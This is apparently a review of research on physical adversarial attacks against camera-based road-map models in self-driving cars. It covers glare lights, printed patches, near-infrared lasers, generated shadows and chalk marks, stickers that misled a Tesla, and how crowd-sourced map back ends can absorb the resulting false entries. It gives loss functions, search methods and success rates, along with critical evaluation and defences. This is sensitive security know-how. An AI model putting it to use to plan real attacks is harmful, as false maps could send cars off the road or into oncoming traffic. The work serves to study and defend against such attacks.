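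To place a light, the program draws the expected glare into the images for each candidate position, runs the map model and keeps the position with the lowest loss. This is a black-box attack. The patch attack is white-box, and the program also adjusts the patch's pattern at each candidate position.

Lou and colleagues defined two goals. One of them, road straightening, removes a turn from the map. Its target V follows the real boundary up to the turn, then continues as a copy of the straight opposite boundary, shifted sideways by the road's width. The loss is the Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other.

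The early-turn attack keeps the turn but moves its boundary outwards, so that the map shows road where there is really a kerb or verge. For each point i on the boundary, let bᵢ be its true position, b̂ᵢ its predicted position, and dᵢ an arrow of length one pointing from the centre of the lane towards the roadside. The outward shift is

Δᵢ = (b̂ᵢ − bᵢ) · dᵢ

The loss falls when Δᵢ is positive and rises when it is negative. A car that follows the resulting map may start its turn too soon and hit the real edge.

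### Lost turns and unsafe paths

To measure the effect on driving, Lou and colleagues passed MapTR's maps to Hybrid A*, a standard path-planning algorithm. They counted a scene as having an unreachable goal if the planner found no valid path to at least one destination. They counted it as unsafe if any planned path crossed the real road boundary. These are the results for the 100 asymmetric scenes:

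| Attack and measure | No interference | Light | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightening: boundary precision | 48.9 | 39.9 | 39.0 |
| Straightening: unreachable goals | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| Early turn: boundary precision | 48.9 | 46.2 | 44.2 |
| Early turn: unsafe paths | 10% | 27% | 21% |

Precision fell from 48.9 to 39.0 per cent. The headline loss of 9.9 per cent is this drop in percentage points, and the relative loss is a fifth. The rate of unsafe paths rose by 17 points to 27 per cent, though the abstract describes it as increasing by up to 27 per cent. The rate of unreachable goals also rose by 17 points, but more than a quarter of the scenes already had one before the attack.

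Early-turn attacks barely changed the map's average precision but more than doubled the rate of unsafe paths. Average precision, the usual accuracy score, allows for small displacements and is calculated over every boundary in the scene, so a small shift at the inside of a corner hardly affects it. The same shift can put a planned path over the kerb, and an engineer who checked only average precision could miss it.

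Lou and colleagues compared their method, which exploits the symmetry bias, with two searches that did not use it. One tried random roadside positions, and the other, particle swarm optimisation, gradually moved a group of candidates towards the best position found so far. Both had the same number of queries. With a light, the better of the two made goals unreachable in 37 per cent of scenes and paths unsafe in 22 per cent, compared with 44 and 27 per cent for the targeted method. Using the bias helped, but searching without it achieved much of the same effect. Small differences deserve caution, because the paper's appendix gives the rate of unsafe paths under the patch attack as 17 per cent, not 21.

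The attacks also worked on more accurate models. For MapQR, a newer design, the straightening attack with a light raised the rate of unreachable goals from 17 to 30 per cent. For GeMap, which pays more attention to the geometry of map elements, a patch raised it from 19 to 39 per cent. A version of GeMap that also used lidar, which neither the light nor the patch disturbed, did better, but the light still raised its rate of unreachable goals from 15 to 27 per cent and its rate of unsafe paths from 10 to 18 per cent.

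The attacker may not know which model a car uses. Hiding a turn from an unfamiliar model seems much easier than making it appear in the wrong place. When Lou and colleagues applied configurations computed for MapTR to VectorMapNet, patches raised the share of unreachable goals from 58 to 73 per cent, and lights raised it to 66 per cent. The early-turn attack did not transfer, and the share of unsafe paths stayed at about 25 per cent.

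The researchers also tested VAD, a single network that builds a map and plans the car's path. Its mean average precision fell from 50.8 to between 19 and 25, and its average path error rose from 0.77 metres to about 3.7 metres. The path error was almost identical for all four combinations of goal and method, which suggests that the interference disrupted the network generally rather than producing the specific false road the attacker wanted.

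All these scenes come from nuScenes, whose training and validation drives cover many of the same places. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that the mean average precision of map models fell by an average of more than 35 points when their training and test places did not overlap. A model that has memorized a junction can draw a turn that is not currently visible. In *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026), the driving model SparseDrive drew a drop-off zone in Singapore before the zone came into view. After training on data from other places, the same model drew only a straight road there. An attack on an unfamiliar road may therefore be easier than the nuScenes results suggest, although the model would also make more mistakes there without an attack.

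The percentages describe forks, merges and similar places, not roads in general. This choice of scenes matters less than it would in a test of average reliability, because an attacker can pick a vulnerable junction.

### Eight junctions in an industrial park

Lou and colleagues repeated the attacks with a real car on closed roads in an industrial park. MapTR processed images from the car's six cameras. The team first drove around the site to map it, then selected eight asymmetric scenes and computed the four attacks for each. They then returned to the same spots and recorded images with and without the interference.

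Without interference, MapTR drew seven of the eight turns correctly and one as a straight road. It drew all eight as straight roads with the light in place, and seven with the patch. At one site the map lost the entrance to a car park, and at another it lost a merging lane, which could leave a car unprepared for traffic joining from the side.

The early-turn attack succeeded in only three scenes with the light and two with the patch. In one of these successes, the map was missing the right-hand boundary. The researchers counted it because this also leaves the planner without a kerb to avoid. They suggest that changing sunlight may have made the patches harder to see. The early-turn attack also relies on a boundary beyond the turn, which is further from the car and gives the network weaker cues.

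A smaller comparison tested whether the light's position mattered. In one asymmetric scene, a light at a random position slightly distorted the map but left the turn in place, while a light at the computed position removed the turn. In one symmetric scene, neither position changed the predicted shape. The comparison illustrates the mechanism, but one scene of each kind is too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

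In two cloudy scenes, both the light and the patch straightened the predicted road each time. At night, only the light did, because the patch was barely visible to the cameras. The early-turn attack worked only once in these extra tests, using the light in a cloudy scene.

MapTR also drew a straight road when a passing vehicle briefly hid the start of a turn, even without the light. Such an obstruction soon moves on, so it is less likely than a fixed light or patch to produce a common-cause error.

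The experiment captured each scene from one position, not over a complete drive past the junction. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect weakens after the car passes the light or patch, so a car that keeps mapping throughout its approach has further chances to record the turn. They warn that a false map could spread through a crowd-sourced system, but they tested only the map built by the car itself. They also did not test a commercial system, where noise filtering and smoothing might remove a short-lived error.

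### Why a second light helps

A single light did not always work, and several of the same researchers later studied the failures. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that the network could often recover a turn from another boundary that was still visible. If glare hides one edge of a side road but the other edge still curves away from the main road, the network can infer that the hidden edge curves too, which the paper calls cross-boundary compensation. Moving the light does not prevent this, because one light can't cover two separate edges at once.

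The method, TwinIR, interferes with the boundary the attacker wants to change and, where this helps, with the boundary that would allow the network to recover. It leaves whatever supports the false shape visible. To straighten a road, it disturbs both curved edges of the turn and leaves the opposite straight edge visible. To bring a turn forward, it disturbs the opposite straight edge, which helps establish the turn's true location, and leaves the boundary beyond the turn visible.

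TwinIR searches for the best single position first. It then looks for a second and keeps it only if the pair achieves a lower loss. Hu and colleagues tested it on the same 100 nuScenes scenes with three map models:

| Model | Unreachable goals: none / one / two lights | Unsafe paths: none / one / two lights |
|---|---|---|
| MGMap | 26 / 40 / 51% | 13 / 26 / 32% |
| MapTR | 27 / 44 / 55% | 10 / 27 / 30% |
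| DAMap | 26 / 41 / 53% | 14 / 25 / 33% |
| Average | 26.33 / 41.67 / 53.00% | 12.33 / 26.00 / 31.67% |

The first light causes most of the increase in failures. On average, it raises the rate of unreachable goals by about 15 points and the rate of unsafe paths by about 14, and the second light adds about 11 and 6 more. Part of the second light's gain may come from more interference and more searching, since TwinIR tests 400 additional candidates for it. TwinIR also drops the second light whenever it doesn't help, so by its own measure it can't do worse than one light.

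A test with up to five lights gives some support to the proposed explanation that most of the evidence for the turn comes from two boundaries. In the straightening attack, the second light reduced mean average precision by 1.2 to 2.2 points, depending on the model, while the next three lights together reduced it by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. If any extra glare were equally useful, the third light should have had about as much effect as the second. A direct test would compare TwinIR with a second light that leaves the compensating boundary visible.

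To prepare TwinIR, the attacker must already have recorded camera images at the junction and be able to query the victim's map model with altered versions of them. Like other black-box attacks, it would be much harder to prepare against a model sealed inside a car.

Hu and colleagues also tried the method on a real vehicle in a closed test field. The predicted road became straighter in one attack and turned earlier in the other, as in the simulation. The researchers show example maps but report no success rate. The vehicle stood at a fixed position for each comparison, and its computer only recorded images for later analysis, so the test did not show what happens when a car builds its map while driving past.

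### Light that cameras record and people hardly see

Two bright flashlights at a junction would attract attention, so TwinIR uses near-infrared light, which has slightly longer wavelengths than visible red light. Human vision fades out at roughly 760 to 780 nanometres. The silicon in ordinary camera sensors responds to wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres, according to *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

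The sensor can't distinguish infrared from visible light by itself, because each pixel measures only how much light arrives, not its wavelength. Red, green and blue filters over the pixels provide the colour information. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) explains that these filters also let some infrared through. The camera records it as if it were visible light, usually as a purple or magenta patch, so the map model receives an image with glare that a person at the roadside would not notice.

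Most cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light, which spoils the colours of a picture. Some carmakers leave the filter out so that the cameras work better in the dark. Sato and colleagues believe the Tesla Model 3's cameras lack the filter, but manufacturers seldom publish such details, and the share of mapping cars with unfiltered cameras is unknown. The cameras in the TwinIR road test had no infrared filter.

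Kühr and colleagues tested their infrared attack on traffic signs using the same type of sensor with and without an infrared-blocking filter. Two classifiers misread every image taken without the filter and none taken with it. A filter should protect a map model equally well, because it removes the infrared before any software processes the image. It would not stop attacks that use a visible flashlight or a printed patch. It may also weaken a camera's night vision, and fitting it to cars already on the road could be impractical.

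There is little evidence that people would overlook the lights. Hu and colleagues compare an ordinary smartphone photograph, which shows little change, with an infrared camera picture, which clearly shows the glare, but they did not ask people whether they noticed anything. Light that is hard to see can still be harmful, and the researchers kept everyone out of the beam while their lasers were on.

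### Training on more forks

Lou and colleagues trace the symmetry bias to three causes. The first is the training data, in which only 2,471 of 10,305 usable frames, or 24 per cent, show asymmetric scenes. The second is the decoder, which lets a straight boundary influence the shape of a curved one. The third is that these models store a line as 20 points that can move independently. This lets them draw complicated curves, but it does not prevent them from flattening a real curve into a straight line.

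They tested a remedy only for the first cause. They fine-tuned the already trained MapTR model, training it for ten more passes through the 2,471 asymmetric frames, and then repeated the attacks on the 100 asymmetric test scenes.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary precision, no interference | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Boundary precision, straightening by light | 40.1 | 46.7 |
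| Boundary precision, straightening by patch | 37.7 | 41.8 |
| Unreachable goals, straightening by light | 44% | 33% |
| Unreachable goals, straightening by patch | 44% | 41% |
| Unsafe paths, early turn by light | 26% | 21% |
| Unsafe paths, early turn by patch | 17% | 18% |

Fine-tuning improved the maps even without an attack, by 3.8 points according to these figures, although the paper's text gives the gain as 5.2. It helped most against the light, where the rate of unreachable goals fell by 11 points to 33 per cent. That was still higher than the original model's 27 per cent without an attack.

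Fine-tuning did very little against patches. The straightening patch lowered boundary precision by 11.2 points in the original model and by 10.9 in the fine-tuned model, which started from a better map. With fine-tuning, unreachable goals fell by only three points, and unsafe paths rose by one. The researchers did not report how often goals are unreachable with the fine-tuned model when there is no attack, so some of the improvement against the light may come from better maps in general rather than greater resistance.

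Fine-tuning could also make the model less accurate on ordinary roads. The original MapTR already predicted 19 of 100 symmetric scenes as asymmetric, and a model fine-tuned only on forks and merges might predict more false turns on straight roads. The published results for the defence cover only asymmetric scenes, although about four in five validation frames are symmetric.

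## Shadows and surface patterns that erase or invent road boundaries

A shadow or a damp stretch of asphalt can make a map model lose a road boundary or draw a false one. Both are normal on a road, unlike glare and printed patches, which software can look for because they don't belong in the scene. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe MIRAGE, a program that searches for changes to a scene that cause these errors. They call such attacks semantic because the attacks alter the content of the scene, such as its lighting or road surface, instead of adding noise to pixels.

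### Searching through plausible versions of a street

MIRAGE uses MagicDrive, a diffusion model trained on driving footage that generates the views from all six cameras around a car. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to predict the random noise added to real images in training, then makes new images by removing noise. MagicDrive works on a latent code, a compressed numerical description of each image, which another network turns back into an image. Similar codes tend to produce the same street with slightly different shadows, moisture or road texture.

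The search begins by encoding the six real images, so that the results show the same street. The program changes each code slightly, adds some noise and has the generator remove the noise. It runs only the last 6 of the generator's 20 steps, which keeps most buildings and vehicles in place but still allows the road surface to change. Throughout, the generator receives the true road layout as a condition that its images should match. Without this condition, it might draw a two-lane road with only one lane, and a map model that detected one lane would be correct.

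MapTR builds a map from the new images, and the program calculates how to change the codes to make that map worse. To remove boundaries, it minimises

λ₁ · mean(c_q) − λ₂ · mean(w_q v_q)

Here c_q is the highest class score in slot q of MapTR's output, v_q measures how widely the slot's points scatter, and w_q gives more weight to confident slots. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms. The first term lowers MapTR's confidence in every map element, and the second scatters the points of any that remain. To add a boundary, the program takes the slots whose points lie nearest a chosen place, raises their boundary scores and pulls their points onto a line across the road. This white-box attack repeats the calculation 30 times.

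An unrestricted search might warp a building or recolour the sky, which no attacker could do to a real street. MIRAGE therefore adds a loss term based on CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same numerical space. This term rewards changes that bring the image closer to a phrase such as "a wet road surface" and penalises distorted cars and unnatural skies.

Even so, the six pictures together may not show a scene that could exist, because the program changes each camera's code separately and only the road layout has to match across the pictures. A shadow in the front view could stop at the edge of the picture instead of continuing into the next one.

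### Lost and invented boundaries on nuScenes

Wang and colleagues compared MIRAGE with two other attacks, testing each on 100 randomly chosen nuScenes scenes. One added noise to every pixel, which an attacker could do only by tampering with the images inside the car. The other was their reconstruction of Lou and colleagues' roadside patch.

| Attack and measure | Pixel noise | Patch | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
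| Removal: boundary detections lost | 72.0% | 19.2% | 57.7% |
| Removal: off-road paths | 55% | 39% | 52% |
| Removal: false stops | 34% | 20% | 33% |
| Injection: change in boundaries per scene | −1.82 | −0.06 | +1.88 |
| Injection: off-road paths | 11% | 3% | 15% |
| Injection: false stops | 25% | 5% | 33% |

MapTR detected an average of 8.14 boundaries per scene in the original images and 3.44 after MIRAGE's removal attack, a fall of 57.7 per cent. In the injection test, MIRAGE raised the count from 9.01 to 10.89, while pixel noise erased real boundaries instead of creating false ones. These are net counts, so they don't show whether each detection matches a real boundary, or whether the extra ones lie where the attacker wanted them.

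To measure the planner rates, Wang and colleagues ran A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, on MapTR's maps. They counted a path as off-road if it crossed a boundary that MapTR had detected in the original images. In the paper's appendix, a path must instead leave the true road area, which could give different results because MapTR misses some real boundaries. A false stop is a path that ends more than 5 metres short of its goal or strays more than 3.5 metres sideways from the original path, so the 33 per cent rate includes swerves. The paper gives no off-road rate for the same scenes without an attack, although the patch's 3 per cent rate in the injection test suggests that the rate without an attack is low in that test's scenes.

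The abstract also says that MIRAGE corrupted 96 per cent of planned paths, but this counts any increase in a path's calculated cost, however small. By the same measure, the patch corrupted 87 per cent of paths in the injection test, even though it hardly changed the number of boundaries.

The main detection figures come from searches without the CLIP term. When Wang and colleagues steered the search towards shadows, it again removed 57.7 per cent of detections and added 2.10 boundaries per scene. Steering it towards wet roads removed 53.8 per cent and added 2.15, so limiting the search to plausible changes weakened the attack only slightly. More seriously, the paper doesn't report how many detections MapTR loses when the generator redraws a street without any adversarial change. In a trial on three scenes, even the smallest change removed 45.5 per cent of detections, and redrawing may explain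 part of that loss.

Wang and colleagues also fed the altered images to VAD, the driving network that plans its own path. MIRAGE's removal images shifted the planned path by an average of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.46 metres for each alternative. Some of the effect carries over to a model whose internals MIRAGE did not use, but the advantage over ordinary noise is only 8 centimetres.

To measure realism, the researchers asked two vision-language models whether a driver might plausibly encounter each scene. One model accepted 80 per cent of MIRAGE's images and the other 84 per cent. Both accepted at least 96 per cent of the original images and at most 9 per cent of those with patches. No people judged the images, and an image can look realistic even if nobody could cast its shadows on that road at that moment.

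### Why cleaning the image restores so little

A carmaker can try to clean camera images before the map model uses them. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, which removes isolated specks. Diffusion purification adds noise to the image and then redraws it with a diffusion model, in the hope of removing the attack along with the noise.

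For removal attacks, the share of lost detections that cleaning restores is

(D − A) / (C − A)

where C is the number of boundaries detected in the original images, A the number after the attack and D the number after cleaning. Median filtering raised the count from 2.28 to 7.01 for pixel noise, but only from 3.44 to 5.12 for MIRAGE. The last column below gives the share of MIRAGE's 1.88 added boundaries that each method eliminated.

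| Cleaning method | Pixel noise: detections restored | MIRAGE: detections restored | MIRAGE: added boundaries eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 54% | 19% | 7% |
| Median filtering | 81% | 36% | 32% |
| Diffusion purification | 80% | 33% | 78% |

Pixel noise varies sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas a shadow darkens hundreds of neighbouring pixels together. A median filter therefore leaves the inside of the shadow almost unchanged, and JPEG compression preserves broad areas of light and dark. Diffusion purification makes an image more like real driving footage, which contains many shadows, so it may not remove them. It eliminated most of the false boundaries, perhaps by smoothing away the line-like features that MIRAGE had created, but restored only about a third of the detections that the removal attack had suppressed.

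The same difficulty arises with photographs that nobody has altered. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) discusses natural adversarial samples, which are ordinary images that a model misclassifies. A network that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail to recognise a shark lying on sand, and a filter has nothing to remove from that picture. Different models often fail on the same image because they have learned the same misleading association, which would help an attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses.

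Tests on digitally altered road images support this explanation. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that uses sunlight to cast bright stripes inside a shadow. The researchers imitated these stripes by brightening parts of the images, and three lane detectors mistook them for painted lines. Blurring and added noise eliminated almost none of the false lines, and JPEG compression at a quality suitable for driving typically eliminated fewer than a quarter. Tracking the lines over several frames worked better, blocking 58.5 to 68 per cent of them. Sunlight is also a drawback for someone attacking a map because it moves, so cars passing at different hours would not all detect the same false line.

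Cleaning may also do worse against pixel noise than the table suggests, because an attacker who expects a filter can include it in the search for effective noise. *DRIFT* (2025) tested such attacks and found that two image classifiers protected by JPEG compression were less than 10 per cent accurate.

Wang and colleagues propose other defences, which they did not test: checking shadows against the sun's position, comparing successive frames, training on altered scenes, and comparing the camera with lidar or radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so a shadow shouldn't affect it, but a wet road is a harder case. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, include wet ground among the conditions that degrade lidar data.

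### Chalk on a closed road

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce MIRAGE's patterns on a private university road closed to other traffic. They fixed a 360-degree camera to the roof of a Tesla, split its footage into six views and ran MapTR on them. They did not use the car's own driving software. They recorded the empty road and ran MIRAGE on the images, once to remove boundaries and once to add them. Two people then copied the main shapes onto the asphalt in pavement chalk, without trying to match their texture or colour, and the team drove the route again.

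The removal pattern erased the lane divider in the middle of the road from MapTR's map but left both road boundaries. The injection pattern caused MapTR to draw a pedestrian crossing around the car and a short piece of boundary on the right, neither of which existed. The digital images had caused much larger errors, including the loss of every map element in the removal test.

So hand-drawn marks can change MapTR's output, but the test can't show how often they do. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. The researchers did not test other chalk shapes, so any bright marks in the same place might have had a similar effect. The paper says in one passage that both recordings took place in the same lighting window and in another that the time of day differed, so lighting may have contributed too. Drivers can also easily see chalk, and rain would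 soon remove it.

### Stickers that a Tesla took for a lane

Years earlier, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) had reported stronger evidence from a moving production car, a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. The researchers first tried to hide a lane line. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers judged that a driver would notice the patches. They suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly covered lines.

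They then created a false lane with only a few small stickers at a junction. With automatic steering on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove towards the oncoming side of the road. Its software also used detected lanes to build a real-time map of its surroundings, so a false lane could affect that map as well as the steering.

Some of the same researchers later automated the search. Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, altered the images reaching the car's lane detector and observed its output, without knowing how the network worked inside. They looked for marks that maximised

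visibility of the false lane / visibility of the mark

Based on the results, the researchers blamed an over-sensitive detector, which accepted faint marks as lines. In a road test at about 40 km/h, the car ended up 5.1 metres off course in the oncoming lane.

Tesla responded that this is "not a real-world concern" because drivers can take over at any time, a response that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings. Jing and colleagues reply that the car moved 5.1 metres sideways in only 0.918 seconds, which is less than a driver's reaction time. That figure is probably too low, since a car leaving a straight course would need a sideways acceleration greater than gravity to move that far in that time. In a mapping fleet, however, the car may still upload the false line even if the driver takes the wheel and corrects its path.

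On the Tesla, inventing a lane was easier than erasing one, but MIRAGE removed more boundaries than it added. This could be because MIRAGE can alter the whole image and needs to succeed only at one moment, whereas a moving car has many chances to detect a real line. MIRAGE's removal rate may therefore overstate how often a boundary would be missing after a complete drive. The Tesla results come from one car model with software from 2018, so they don't show how current cars would respond.

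### The same mistakes without an attacker

MapTR makes similar errors in unaltered footage. Wang and colleagues found that it missed at least one boundary or lane divider in 5,860 of 6,008 nuScenes samples (97.5 per cent), though most of these errors were slightly shortened lines that would not cause problems for a planner. In 150 of the worst samples, which do not represent ordinary driving, the off-road rate reached 24 to 28 per cent, depending on the type of failure. In about 20 minutes of their own footage, the researchers also found that MapTR missed boundaries near strong shadows and detected false ones on unusual surfaces, but they did not measure how often.

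Bad weather and camera faults cause larger losses. Hao and colleagues simulated eight such problems at three levels of severity and calculated how much of its normal accuracy each model kept. The averages for the eight main camera-only models ranged from 41 to 57 per cent. Snow reduced accuracy the most because it covers the markings. Combining several frames raised one model's average from 47.1 to 55.5 per cent.

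A second source of information can also reduce accidental errors. *SATMapTR* (2025) adds satellite images to the camera views. MapTRv2, a camera-only successor to MapTR, lost more than twice as much accuracy as the combined system in simulated snow and about four times as much in low light. A satellite image taken on another day would not show a shadow or chalk mark that appeared this morning, but the paper tested ordinary faults, not attacks.

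These accidental failures make deliberate ones harder to recognise. If a car uploads only lines and coordinates, the back end cannot distinguish a boundary missed because of a natural shadow from one that an attacker removed. Accidents can also produce common-cause errors, since a snowfall covers the same markings for every car that passes that day.

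## How one deceived detector becomes an entry in the shared map

A single car's report of a false sign does not normally change a crowd-sourced map. The back end compares it with reports from other cars, which removes most accidental errors but not necessarily errors that several cars make for the same reason. Whether such a shared error enters the map depends on how the back end groups reports, how much agreement it requires, and how it treats cars that passed the location and reported nothing.

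### Sorting reports by type, then by place

In Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues' design, the back end cleans the incoming reports and converts their positions to a common coordinate system. It groups the reports by sign type, then clusters nearby positions within each type. Each cluster becomes one sign, placed at a weighted average of the reported positions. The back end compares these signs with the stored map and adds new signs, removes outdated ones, or corrects the position or type of existing ones.

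The researchers compared four clustering algorithms. DBSCAN links reports within a set distance of each other, here 4 metres, and discards isolated reports as noise. HDBSCAN does the same at several distances and keeps the clusters that persist. K-means divides the reports into a fixed number of clusters and places a sign at the average of each, so one stray report can pull a sign out of position. K-medoids avoids this by using an actual report as the centre.

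They tested the algorithms on a simulated fleet of 50 cars, using a 1.2-kilometre stretch of urban road that a real Renault test vehicle had driven and 33 signs from a commercial HD map. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of mapped signs that exist) with recall (the share of real signs that the map contains).

| Algorithm | F1, sorted by type first | F1, not sorted first |
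|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 90.6% | 71.2% |
| K-means | 86.2% | 82.5% |
| HDBSCAN | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| K-medoids | 53.8% | 25.5% |

DBSCAN performed best even though the researchers gave K-means and K-medoids the correct number of signs, which a real back end would not have. Its precision of 93.5 per cent and recall of 87.9 per cent correspond to 29 correct signs, 2 false ones and 4 missing ones. So even without an attack, a short stretch of map built from 50 cars' data contained a few errors.

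Sorting by type first helps because cities often mount several signs on one pole, and clustering by position alone tends to merge them. But if someone alters a real 50 km/h sign so that some cars read it as 80, and the software treats the two limits as different types, the reports form two clusters at the same pole. Two signs on one pole are normal, so the back end has no geometric reason to reject either cluster.

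In the simulation, a car that misreads a sign picks a wrong type at random, so wrong readings spread over many types and rarely form a cluster. An altered sign would tend to produce the same wrong reading each time.

### How many cars are enough

Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues then varied the fleet from 5 to 50 cars, using DBSCAN with sorting by type, and ran each fleet size ten times. The average F1 score rose from about 0.75 with 5 cars to about 0.95 with more than 25. The counts of false and missing signs levelled off at around 30 cars, after which only position accuracy improved. The researchers conclude that about 30 journeys by different vehicles seem to be enough for an area like this one.

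They also scored each map with a measure of their own, GOSPA_M, which combines errors of position with false and missing signs:

GOSPA_M = √( MSE_M + (c²/2) × (FN + FP)/TP )

TP is the number of mapped signs that match a real one, FP is the number of false signs, and FN is the number of missing ones. MSE_M is the average squared distance between the matched signs and their true positions. The constant c is the maximum distance at which a mapped sign can match a real one, and it also determines how heavily false and missing signs count. The result is in metres, and a perfect map scores zero.

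The best clustering result had a GOSPA_M of 0.76 metres. If c is 2 metres (the matching distance the simulation uses for tracking), the six false or missing signs account for about 70 per cent of the squared score.

The measure treats all signs alike, so one dangerous error can have little effect on the score. With the same value of c, a map with all 33 signs in exactly the right place plus one false speed limit would score √(2 × 1/33), or 0.25 metres, which is far better than the best simulated map.

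The back end in this design keeps collecting data until the map reaches a required quality, and GOSPA_M is one of the measures it calculates. In the simulation, the researchers could compare each map with the true one, but a back end has no true map of a road that has just changed, and they do not specify what it would use instead. If it relied on agreement between reports, a false sign that most cars detected would count as good data.

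All the false signs in the simulation were random, and no car met a deliberately misleading object. The levelling-off at 30 journeys therefore shows how many cars it takes to average out random errors, but it doesn't measure resistance to an attack.

### Merging lane lines

Lane lines need a different method, because two cars may detect different stretches of the same line, each with its own positioning error. *HD Map Generation from Noisy Multi-Route Vehicle Fleet Data on Highways* (Immel, Fehler and colleagues, 2023) merges lines that Mercedes-Benz cars had already detected. The software picks one drive as a guide and takes a cross-section of the road every 2 metres along it. At each cross-section, it records where every car's detected lines cross.

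The crossings are blurred because satellite positioning may place a whole drive a metre too far left or right. To correct this, the software uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between two estimates. It groups the crossings into lines, given the current position of each drive, then shifts the drives sideways so that the groups become tighter, and repeats. The shifts o minimise

Σᵢ Var(cᵢ(o)) + Σᵢ exp(−s·dᵢ²)

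Here cᵢ(o) is group i after the shifts, Var is its spread, and dᵢ is its distance from the nearest group of the same type. The second term uses dᵢ to discourage the software from pushing two separate lines together. The constant s depends on the expected lane width. Each drive gets a single shift that moves all its lines by the same amount.

The researchers used 134 recordings from 29.1 kilometres of motorway carriageway near Stuttgart. The merged lines lay an average of 0.49 metres from lines drawn by hand on satellite images. Most of this error came from positioning and shrank as more cars passed. The researchers recommend well over 18 drives at each place.

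The formula measures how well the drives agree, not how close they are to the real road. If every car detected the right-hand boundary half a metre too far out, the group would be as tight as before and the error would stay. If only 9 of 30 cars had this error, the line would still move by roughly 15 centimetres, because the software smooths each group so heavily that its peak lies close to the average.

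Where a group of solid-line detections overlaps a group of dashed ones, the software deletes the group with fewer points. This removes occasional misreadings, but if a marking misled most of the cars, the rule would delete the correct line. Immel and colleagues did not test either situation, so these consequences are inferences from their method.

### Thirty journeys past one object

A simple voting rule shows how strongly the result depends on whether cars err independently. Suppose 30 cars pass a place, and the back end maps a sign there if at least 15 report it. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues do not publish a minimum number of reports, so this threshold is only an illustration. If each car reports the sign with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it enters the map is

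P = Σₖ₌₁₅³⁰ C(30, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k cars out of 30.

A false detection that occurs by accident on 2 per cent of journeys has about a 4 in 10¹⁸ chance of being reported by at least 15 of 30 cars, the number needed to enter the map. That chance is negligible even for a map of every road in the world. A poster that deceives each passing car with probability 0.7 gets the false sign into the map 99.4 per cent of the time, even though nearly a third of the cars are not deceived.

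Hiding a sign has a similar effect. If a patch makes each car miss a real sign with probability 0.7, an average of 9 cars report it, and the sign falls short of the threshold 98.3 per cent of the time. Fooling each car that often is harder than with a false sign because a hiding attack must work throughout the car's approach, as *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* showed.

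An altered sign can produce both errors at once. If 70 per cent of cars read the 50 sign as 80 and the rest read it correctly, then in 98.3 per cent of cases the wrong limit passes the threshold and the right one fails.

These examples assume that each car's result is independent once the poster or patch is in place. Real results would also vary with light and weather, which affect many cars at once. Suppose a poster works on 95 per cent of cars in sunshine and 45 per cent under cloud, each kind of day is equally likely, and all 30 journeys take place on one day. The average success rate is still 70 per cent, but the chance of a false entry drops from 99.4 to about 68 per cent. A back end that collects reports over several days would remove much of the effect of any one day's weather, whether it helped or hindered the attacker.

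### What adding cars can and cannot correct

The next table keeps the same rule, that at least half the cars must report the sign, and changes the number of journeys.

| Chance that each car reports a false sign | 10 journeys | 30 journeys | 100 journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00007% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 40% | 36.7% | 17.5% | 2.7% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |

With enough cars, the back end can estimate very precisely how often detectors report a sign at that spot, but this rate doesn't establish whether the sign exists. More journeys make a false sign less likely to enter the map if each car's chance of reporting it is below the threshold, as with independent errors, but more likely if a strong common cause pushes that chance above the threshold.

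An attack that works on only 40 per cent of cars would usually fail under this rule. It could succeed, especially on a busy road, if the back end required a fixed number of reports instead of a fixed share of the traffic. If 15 reports were always enough and a poster deceived one car in ten, the probability that the false sign had entered the map would be above 99 per cent after 300 journeys. DBSCAN on its own has this weakness because it forms clusters from the reports it receives and ignores cars that passed without reporting a sign.

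Shared software makes common-cause errors more likely. Cars with the same detector respond to the same colours and shapes, so a pattern that deceives one will often deceive the others. Suppose the poster deceives the detector in half of the 30 cars 70 per cent of the time, and a different detector in the other half only 5 per cent of the time. The false sign then reaches 15 reports in about 4 per cent of cases, compared with 99.4 per cent if all 30 cars use the first detector.

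Cars of different brands do not necessarily provide this protection, because several carmakers buy their camera systems from Mobileye and send data to it. Their cars may still run different software versions or have cameras in different positions, and no published figures show how often they make the same errors.

Attacks on predicted road shape may affect a fleet less consistently than a poster that imitates a sign. Lou and colleagues chose each light's position for images taken from one place on the road. Cars in another lane, or with cameras at another height, would see the glare over a different part of the scene. In one of their tests, the light still removed the turn from the map while pedestrians crossed the road, as long as they didn't block the car's view of the light. In real traffic, other vehicles would sometimes block it.

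### How one report brings in more

A false report can also change which data the back end receives. Under the upload rule of Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues, deceived cars upload when a poster first appears, because the sign they detect differs from their on-board maps. The other cars detect no change and upload nothing. If the back end treated those first reports as a representative sample of passing cars, every car would seem to have detected the false sign.

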